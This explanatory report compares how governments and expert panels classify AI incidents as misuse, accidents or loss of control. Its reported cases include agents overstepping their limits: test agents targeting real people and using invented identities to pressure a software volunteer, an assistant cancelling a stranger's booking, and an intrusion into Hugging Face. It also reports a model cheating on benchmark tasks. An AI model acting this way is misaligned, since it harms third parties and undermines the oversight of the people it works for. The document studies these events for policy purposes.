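# How governments sort AI incidents into misuse, accident and loss of control, and what gets misfiled

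## The three labels and the questions behind them

Governments, international expert panels and public databases keep track of incidents in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm, and many sort them by cause, often using the same three labels. *Misuse*, or "malicious use" in some documents, means that a person intentionally used an AI system to cause harm. An *accident*, or "malfunction", is harm that nobody intended and that came from a system's failure or from the way people built or ran it. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human control, though documents differ on how complete and lasting this must be. The choice of label matters in practice because different causes need different responses, such as police work for fraud and better engineering for a badly built product.

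A swindler who clones a man's voice and phones his mother for money is misusing AI. AI-assisted fraud is already routine: CTV News' *AI isn’t the biggest cybersecurity problem. People are* gives an FBI figure of more than $893 million that Americans lost to AI-related scams in one year. An accident can involve an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions toward a goal rather than only answering questions. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing agents back to the people who run them, someone misconfigures a company's price-monitoring agent, and it sends so many requests to another firm's service that the service fails. Loss of control would include a household assistant that keeps ordering groceries after its owner has told it to stop and tried to switch it off. Researchers who use the term usually have far more capable systems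 in mind, but this example shares the essential feature that nobody can direct or stop the system.

Each label depends on a different question. Misuse depends on what a person intended. An accident is a failure that nobody intended. Loss of control depends on whether anyone can still direct or stop the system, regardless of intent. One event can therefore fit two labels, and a fix for one problem can worsen another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system also obeys people with bad goals. They think this trade-off is avoidable in principle.

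### Where the scheme came from

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was an early attempt to classify how AI systems become dangerous. Its matrix had two rows, for before and after deployment, and four columns for the cause. A system could become dangerous on purpose (a saboteur alters it), by mistake (it has a bug, or its designers specified a goal badly), through its environment (a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory) or independently (it improves itself and adopts its own goals). The first, second and fourth columns correspond to misuse, accident and loss of control. But the matrix sorted systems, not events, and Yampolskiy conceded that most problems fitted several boxes and that he had put each in the likeliest one.

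By 2019 most policy discussions used a simpler split between misuse and accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels describe only the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in unintended ways. Their example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third, "structural" perspective for cases where changing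 one person's behaviour would barely affect the risk.

The labels also handle negligence poorly. The Uber engineers did not want anyone to die, but they chose to disable a brake, and the word "accident" plays down that choice. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent but unintended events between the two labels. The researcher Rohin Shah saw less of a problem for products, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah agreed that the word suggests nobody is at fault in other settings.

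Shah is also the first author of the version that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
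- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

Loss of control is not one of the paper's four areas. The paper treats it as a domain of harm, like cyberattack, and includes its active form under misalignment. The areas group risks that call for similar defences. The paper states outright that this grouping is "not a categorization", so using it to sort real events goes beyond its intended purpose. The areas also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

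Other work that builds on Yampolskiy keeps the questions separate instead of combining them into labels. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and coded each risk separately for the entity that causes it (human or AI), for intent and for timing. About a fifth of the coded risks still fell under "other" for the entity, because the source was vague or the risk came from people and AI systems acting on each other.

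### Eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions distinguish the labels. In each, the *operator* is whoever runs the system, including a criminal.

The first question is whether a person intended harm. Chocron and colleagues draw the same line, and specify that it concerns only intent, not how bad the harm was or whether the operator is responsible for it. The second is whether the system went beyond what its operator authorised. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, counts any action aimed at a resource outside the permitted set as unauthorised, "regardless of intent". The third is whether the operator could still stop the system. This question has to name the operator because, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, control always belongs to somebody at some level. For example, a criminal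 may have firm control of an agent that its developer cannot control at all.

| Harm intended? | Beyond orders? | Still stoppable? | Example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | A gang's agents break into networks as told | Misuse |
| Yes | No | No | A malicious program spreads by itself and its author cannot recall it | Misuse, arguably also loss of control |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An extortionist's agent destroys the data that the extortionist wanted to ransom | None agreed |
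| Yes | Yes | No | An attacker's agent picks targets of its own and ignores its recall | None agreed |
| No | No | Yes | A badly configured agent floods another firm's service | Accident |
| No | No | No | Permitted trading systems drain a market faster than people can react | Accident or loss of control |
| No | Yes | Yes | An assistant cancels a stranger's booking to get its owner a place | None agreed |
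| No | Yes | No | A system evades shutdown and pursues aims nobody gave it | Loss of control |

The case in the top row is easy to classify. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that gave AI agents stolen login details and let them move through victims' networks. The agents did what the gang wanted, so the existing label of misuse fits.

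An attacker's agent that exceeds the attacker's orders is harder to place. The nearest real case is JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig judged to be the first documented extortion operation run from end to end by a language model. According to WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on the case, the encryption made the data unrecoverable, so a victim who learned of this would have nothing to buy back. The agent may have departed from its operator's aim, or the operator may have been bad at extortion. The latter is closer to the view of an analyst at the security firm Expel, reported by Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, that an unskilled person still directed the model. The two accounts also differ on whether the attacker left a Bitcoin address for payment. The attacker's orders are not public, and the second question can't be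 answered without them.

Filing such a case under misuse is correct but incomplete, because it hides a problem with the remedy. If the agent did overstep, the usual fix, making the agent more obedient, would have given the extortionist a better tool.

Some schemes also blur the line between misuse and loss of control. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has a class called "Rogue Agents". As *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reproduces it, the class covers both agents that behave harmfully outside their authorised scope and agents that an adversary operates. A count of "rogue agents" on that definition would mix agents that disobeyed their operators with agents that did what a malicious operator wanted.

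An incident is both an accident and a loss of control when nobody meant harm and the system did its permitted job too fast for anyone to intervene. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts this overlap and divides loss of control into an accidental kind and an adversarial kind, in which the system works to undermine human control. The accidental kind calls for something like a circuit breaker, while the adversarial kind calls for an escalating response.

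The most contested row is the one where nobody intended harm, the system overstepped, and the operator could still shut it down. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. *Incident Report* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes a more serious case. In July 2026 AISI set agents a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

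Both stories show how hard the second question can be to answer. The man at the gym asked for a result and, as far as the account shows, set no limits on the means. AISI calls its agents' actions unsanctioned, but it had deliberately given them internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. Instructions often leave limits unstated, and two honest investigators could disagree about whether that counts as authorisation. Google DeepMind's scheme does not settle the AISI case either, because the classification depends on what the agent believed, which AISI could not establish. The case is misalignment if the agent knew it was acting on real people against its developer's wishes, but it looks more like a mistake if the agent thought the whole thing was an exercise.

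The third question depends on timing. The behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July. Staff shut everything down within about an hour of an alert, so the operator could have stopped the agents at any point, but for three days nobody knew about the behaviour.

### Capability, propensity and autonomy

Accounts of such events also use three other terms, often where a cause belongs. *Capability* is what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when it has the chance. *Autonomy* is how much it does without a person approving each step.

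AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access open and the developers' misuse filters off. Agents went out of bounds in ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in nine of its 43, or about one in five. Mythos 5 had the same abilities and freedom in its other 34 runs but stayed within the task, so capability and autonomy alone cannot explain why some runs went wrong.

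Propensity does not explain it either, since a rate of one in five doesn't show why something happened on a given occasion. The rate is also rough, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and because in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

Bouke puts the relation into a formula. At each attempt, the chance *e* that an agent produces an effect outside its permitted scope is

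*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let the try succeed. In one study that Bouke re-analyses, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.5 for *b*, at the level of whole runs: the surroundings stopped about half. Nor is *a* a fixed trait of the model. On a benchmark of tasks with contradictory requirements, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, and 9% once it could flag a task for a human. It was the same model with the same skills, and what had changed was that it had a way out.

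Autonomy is something people grant to AI systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from 695 recorded incidents, treats it that way and examines how failures change as people grant more of it. A person's decision to stop checking each step may well be a cause of an incident, and an investigator can identify who made that decision and when. A report that only uses the word "autonomy" leaves out both details.

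### Risks and incidents

Most of the research schemes above sort *risks*, which are things that may happen. An *incident* is something that did, although official definitions disagree on whether it must have caused harm or whether a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, also counts. (A *hazard* is the condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident.)

The difference matters for filing because the writer of a risk scenario decides the cause, while an investigator has to find it, sometimes with limited information. A scenario that begins "A terrorist uses a model to..." is misuse by definition. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the platform detected and contained the attack, but Chocron and colleagues note that it had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. To the platform's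 defenders, a criminal's agent and a runaway test could look much the same.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of real events as an unsolved problem. MIT's causal scheme, for example, was designed for risks, but the AI Incident Tracker now applies it to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues think definitions must eventually agree because legal duties depend on them, but they do not want a single taxonomy, since they think a database can use several at once.

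A tally of incidents does not measure the risk either. Bouke audited 22 public reports of agents that acted, or tried to act, outside their permitted scope. Only one event took place in ordinary deployment. The other 21 came from evaluations, internal tests and training, where developers and testers keep logs and look for problems. In 20 of the 22, the agent's environment let the out-of-scope action take effect. This is partly evidence of weak barriers, but people also mostly report the attempts that got through, and the reports do not include a count of those the barriers blocked.

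## Summit declarations and the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on a joint statement about AI risk. The UK Government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its central sentence traces substantial risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

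The declaration's two categories, intentional misuse and unintended control problems, don't cover every case. A badly built product that hurts someone while its operator stays in full control fits neither category, and neither does a program that a saboteur deliberately sets loose so that nobody can recall it. A few lines later, the governments described harm as "either deliberate or unintentional", which covers every case but leaves out control. The declaration never uses the words "accident" or "incident".

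The governments left classification to each country, "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A written statement to the UK Parliament about the summit named misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as three pressing concerns. Leaps in capability aren't a cause of harm in the same sense as the other two, since they do damage only through misuse, failure or loss of control.

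### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three texts, which the Australian Department of Industry reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration with an attached statement of intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer, more specific statement. The regulatory news service MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements.

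The ministers turned Bletchley's two risks, misuse and control, into examples of "severe risk". They narrowed misuse to models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. They left out cybersecurity, which the Bletchley text had named beside biotechnology as a special concern. They described the control risk much more concretely, as a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

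This is the most useful passage in the summit texts for sorting real events. An investigator with good logs can often establish whether an agent got round a safeguard or copied itself without permission. It is much harder to check for "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", because that requires knowing what everybody intended. However, the ministers wrote these criteria to judge models, not to record events.

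Two smaller changes in Seoul also matter. Ministers paired misuse with "misalignment", which refers to a fault in the system's aims, whereas the Bletchley text had described a problem of control. An agent can escape control even if it has no aims its developer would reject, for instance because someone gave it the wrong permissions. The leaders' statement of intent introduced incidents as a subject for cooperation, listing "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps governments might take, but it does not define a safety incident.

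The Seoul ministers had hoped to develop proposals on dangerous capabilities before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and that the United States and Britain refused. The coverage stressed inequality, support for developing countries and a diverse AI industry. Britain had hosted the first summit and the United States is home to most leading AI companies, so without them the Paris text could not succeed the Bletchley wording, whatever it said about risk.

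Both countries returned to endorse the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, as did China. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations.) The declaration covers access to computing, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. It does not mention misuse, accidents or loss of control, or use the word "risk".

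One phrase from the 2023 Bletchley declaration survived in altered form. At Bletchley, governments called deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The accompanying measures are mostly voluntary, and industry leads some of them. So many governments may have endorsed the New Delhi text because it required so little of them on this subject. It has more backers than any other summit declaration, but it is also the only one that gives no help in classifying an incident.

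### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The same process also produced a more detailed scheme. The governments at Bletchley had asked for a shared scientific assessment, and its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. The UK Government commissioned it, according to IISD, a think tank that follows international negotiations. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments sponsored the report's categories but did not adopt them.

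The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, with these subheadings:

- Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions: reliability challenges; loss of control.
- Systemic risks: labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy.

These groups, like the labels misuse, accident and loss of control, are defined by different tests, so one event can fit several. Systemic risk adds another test, which is how widely society has adopted the technology.

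Loss of control shares the malfunctions group with fabricated facts, faulty code and misleading advice. There is a good case for this grouping, because a malfunctioning product normally has a manufacturer, and the label therefore directs attention to the company that built the system and to engineering as the remedy. Investigators also don't have to decide whether a machine "wanted" anything.

The two subheadings, reliability and loss of control, cause problems when used to file events. Bengio and colleagues reserve loss of control for systems that are outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. An agent that breaks its limits and is then shut down therefore cannot go under loss of control. If it counts as a malfunction, it has to go under reliability, along with a chatbot that invents a legal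 citation.

That is a poor fit for something like the agent in AISI's July test that made up identities to pressure a software volunteer. The agent pursued its task with some skill, by means its operator had not authorized, so it was not unreliable in the ordinary sense. A more reliable agent of the same kind might have succeeded. Engineers reduce fabricated citations by lowering an error rate, but competent rule-breaking calls for limits on what the agent can reach and for someone to watch the logs. A tally under these headings would also show no losses of control as long as every system could eventually be switched off, and a reader might take that zero as evidence about how agents behave.

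Cyberattacks raise the opposite problem, because their only subheading is under malicious use. When an agent breaks into a computer network without anyone wanting it to, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the event belongs under malicious use by subject but in a different group by cause.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, instead uses five groups and puts loss of control under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Its contributors include many Chinese companies and institutes. This classification keeps runaway systems separate from wrong answers, but it does so by sorting by consequence. A household assistant that nobody can switch off is out of control, but it doesn't fit this group if all it does is order too many groceries.

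### The meanings of "systemic risk"

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls its third group "systemic risks", meaning risks that come from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. A footnote notes that the EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, applies the term to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The report's definition concerns how harm builds up through mass use, while the Act's concerns how much harm a model could do, whatever the route.

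The two meanings of "systemic" can classify the same case in opposite ways. Suppose a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. This is malicious use in the report's scheme, but a clear example of systemic risk in the EU sense, because one model could contribute to harm on a huge scale. A gradual fall in hiring for junior writers, spread over thousands of employers and several competing models, is systemic in the report's sense, but it would be hard to attribute large-scale harm to any particular model. Merging two sets of records by matching the word "systemic" would therefore put job losses and weapons cases in the same category.

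The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, also uses "systemic risk" for conflict or collusion among interacting AI agents. It applies the same term to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users and flattering them whether or not they are right. Sycophancy can appear in a single product in a single conversation, which is far from an economy-wide effect.

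The panel's overall scheme divides the field by subject rather than cause, into seven domains: AI science; societal applications such as health and education; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. Loss of control falls in the security domain as an "alignment" concern, grouped with bias, deception and sycophancy because in each the system's behaviour departs from human goals. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs this panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the difference between the schemes can't simply reflect two camps with rival theories. The panel has a far wider brief, which includes opportunities, and its domains help a ministry find the relevant chapter.

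| Harm | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations panel | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system escapes human control | Malfunctions | Security, systems and environment | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| AI reduces demand for some workers | Systemic risks | Economy | Social cognition and structural risks |
| Someone spreads fake videos to deceive the public | Malicious use | Human rights, information and democracy | Information integrity risks |

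### One death, three headings

The panel's examples include a case that a mother described to the US Congress. A companion chatbot, a program designed for emotionally engaging conversation, had drawn her 14-year-old son into an intense fantasy. When he disclosed severe distress, it stayed in character and did not suggest professional help. He took his own life soon afterwards.

The International AI Safety Report discusses psychological dependence on chatbots, and deaths after long conversations with them, under malicious use, in its chapter on manipulation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge there that some of these harms are unintentional. They also discuss emotional dependence under risks to human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk. Malicious use seems to be ruled out in this case because nobody in the account set out to hurt the boy, and a chatbot that fails to respond properly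 to a child in crisis appears to have malfunctioned.

For a record of this one death, "malfunction" is a better label than "systemic", because a particular company ran the product and could have changed it. "Systemic" describes a pattern among the tens of millions of people who use such apps. But the United Nations panel attributes sycophancy to people's preference for agreeable answers and to a drive to prolong conversations. If that is right, the chatbot may have been doing what its makers had optimised it to do, in which case "malfunction" would hide a design decision, much as "accident" did for the disabled brake in the Uber crash.

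Overlap between categories causes few problems in a report about risk, which can cover a subject in two chapters and add a cross-reference. The International AI Safety Report does this repeatedly, as when its manipulation chapter refers readers to the chapters on crime, human autonomy and loss of control. A register of incidents has to produce counts, and cross-references don't help with that unless the register allows several labels per event and its users know that the category totals will add up to more than the number of events.

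The 2026 edition deliberately covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. This narrower scope makes sense for a publication meant to complement the UN panel's, but a database that borrowed the 2026 edition's headings would have no obvious place for a recruitment tool that rejects women. The UN panel and the World Internet Conference group both exclude military AI, so neither scheme was built for an incident involving a weapon.

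Forward-looking documents also reflect the evidence available when they were written. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was reporting accumulating evidence of agents already violating their instructions. Such documents help investigators know what to look for, and the Seoul ministers' examples of evading oversight would make a decent checklist. But they can't help investigators choose an explanation when the evidence from a past event is incomplete. The UN panel comes closest to a practical instruction when it says that incident reporting must "account for attribution and operational control". This means a record should identify whose system it was and who was running it, which an investigator can look for before choosing a label.

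### Which events would governments report to each other?

In the second half of 2026, governments moved from describing AI risks to discussing how to notify one another of incidents. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump spoke of an agreed need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after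 the talks contained that agreement.

An official could not tell from any of these phrases which events to report. That could be a serious problem for an incident channel, because its most valuable use may be to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose a test agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company's network. The defenders, like Hugging Face's in July, might not know whose agent it was, and they would have good reason to suspect a hostile state. American officials would need to know that the channel covers intrusions nobody ordered, and they might not report one if they thought of "AI incidents" as product failures. Chinese officials would need some reason to believe the explanation.

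On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office listed the compact's aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand* as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators would still have to settle what counts as an incident.

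Governments could start from the definition that Qiao and colleagues published the same month, which covers any event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, property loss, infringed rights or disruption to critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so a government could report an event before settling its cause. But it does require a consequence, and AISI found no real-world harm from the pressure on the software volunteer, so Britain would not have had to report that episode under this definition. Qiao and colleagues do treat sharing near misses as part of good preparation. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

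## National strategies in Britain, China, the United States and India

A government that sorts AI harms by cause must also decide which office handles each cause. This is easy for fraud but harder when an agent damages another organisation's computers without being told to, even if its operator can still switch it off. Britain, China, the United States and India each have official categories that could cover such an event, but they rarely name an office to handle it.

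### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The official reason, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate, was to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The government's announcement gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. The government also set up a criminal misuse team, which AISI runs jointly with the Home Office.

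Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complaining in the January debate that the new name muddled "two distinct concepts". "Safety" usually covers harm nobody intended, while "security" suggests an adversary. But AISI's work narrowed less than its name did. According to the House of Lords Library, its control team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people check actions that an AI monitor has flagged. Its alignment team funds research into making systems follow human intentions. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that AISI studies both the capabilities that could help a system evade control and models' propensity to take misaligned actions.

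*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but still argues for separate frameworks for misuse and control risks. It separates them because misuse comes from someone outside the system, while loss of control comes from the system itself. The paper accepts that loss of control could also lead to a cyberattack or help someone build a weapon. One institute can study both risks if its staff don't treat a test of what a criminal could do with a model as a test of what the model would do unprompted.

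Other bodies handle most ordinary accidents. Britain has no law specific to AI, so existing regulators each deal with its use in their own industries. This works well for a diagnostic tool, because a health regulator already understands the harm, but less well for a general-purpose agent that crosses from one company's network into another's, because neither the agent nor the damage belongs to a particular industry. Government guidance tells regulators it is "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system's operations, but the principles behind that guidance have no statutory force.

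### AI in Britain's risk registers

Britain's system for national emergencies starts from a simpler division between malicious threats and non-malicious risks such as accidents and natural hazards, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on emergency planning. A lead government department assesses each serious risk and makes sure someone has planned the response.

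An AI agent that breaks into a network without being told to fits this division badly. It is non-malicious by intent, like a flood, but unlike a flood it can look for another way in when it is blocked, and defenders need the same skills against it as against a human intruder.

The registers also divide risks by speed. The National Risk Register covers acute emergencies, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 slower problems, including AI. The AI entry, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", is listed beside changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer from February, Jarvis (2026) confirmed that the 2025 National Risk Register also treated AI as a chronic risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept a separate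 AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

The Cabinet Office describes chronic risks as threats that "gradually undermine our economy, security, and way of life". That fits job losses or declining trust in public information, but not what AISI's test agents did in July 2026. The difference affects planning because a department must write a reasonable worst-case scenario for every risk in the National Risk Register and estimate its likelihood over the next two to five years. A chronic risk can go without this assessment even if one form of it could become an emergency overnight.

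The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. Defence Online (2026) reported seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and a range of cyber threats. Some entries are defined more by what fails than by who caused the failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "digital outage" entry that covers the loss of communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems, with an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Planners could probably use much of their preparation for such an outage if an AI agent caused it.

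The Cabinet Office's progress report, published the same day, still discussed AI under longer-term challenges. It listed jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes there, but not agents exceeding their instructions, as AISI's own agents began to do eleven days later.

### Who in Whitehall answers for loss of control?

Before July 2026, the natural answer was DSIT, which housed AISI and kept the AI risk register. It also ran the Central AI Risk Function, a unit that worked with AISI to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. MI5, the domestic security service, usually deals with spies and terrorists, but it was also preparing for AI threats that might have no hostile person behind them. In October 2025 its head, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke of possible future risks from autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and said that AI might never "mean" harm but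 could still cause it.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, addressed responsibility in *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, a report by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which preserves a copy of the think tank's page, dates the report to 3 February 2026, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes it as a study of the gaps in how the British government governs the risk. Later that month, a parliamentary question asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. The responsible minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to AISI's research. Research can help ministers judge how likely loss of control is, but someone still has to decide who would contact the companies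 involved and who could order a shutdown.

In July the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI, AI strategy and public-sector use of AI to the Cabinet Office, and announced an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department. RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* welcomed this change because seven departments had previously shared that area. As a result, a fake video and an AI-assisted break-in can belong to different ministries, even though both are misuse.

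The fact sheet does not mention the Central AI Risk Function or the AI risk register. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that ministers had admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one. One clear advantage of the move is that the people who study runaway agents are now in the Cabinet Office with the COBR Directorate, which runs the government's response to national crises. But the government gave the AI Taskforce a different job, to drive overall AI strategy and unlock opportunities for growth and better public services.

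On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair, and proposed an international Manchester Compact. A committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments but is less suited to the routine planning that Britain normally expects of a lead department. The announcement does not name a lead department for loss of control.

Ministers have described the summer's events quite precisely. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament in September, Narayan (2026) said that agents had taken consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended", referring to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported. Officials could use this description early in an investigation, before they know whether a machine had hostile aims or whether anyone could still stop it. If they made it a category, they could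 then assign responsibility for such incidents.

Victims may know little about an attack at first. After another incident that autumn, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. Speed is reasonable evidence that AI was involved, but it does not show that a person ordered the attack. A planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly avoid this problem by requiring providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. They could report what happened to them before anyone knew whose agent was responsible.

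### China's two frameworks

China's main official classification is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyber emergencies, produced it in September 2025 with other institutions, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It divides risks into three groups according to where they arise:

- Risks inherent in the technology, such as unreliable models and poisoned training data.
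- Risks from applying the technology, including cyberattacks, physical harm and the manipulation of public opinion.
- Risks that follow indirectly from its use, such as effects on employment, the environment and ethics.

The framework's groups don't separate misuse from accidents. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a power grid and an engineer who gives a grid agent the wrong settings both fall under risks from applying the technology. The framework discusses the more extreme form of loss of control under indirect ethical risks. In that form, AI systems copy themselves, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. An agent that only exceeds its permissions would fit better in one of the first two groups.

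The framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It means losing control of the knowledge, and the danger is that an extremist will use it. Most other schemes would file that under misuse, so the phrase would cause the same trouble in merged records as "systemic risk" does.

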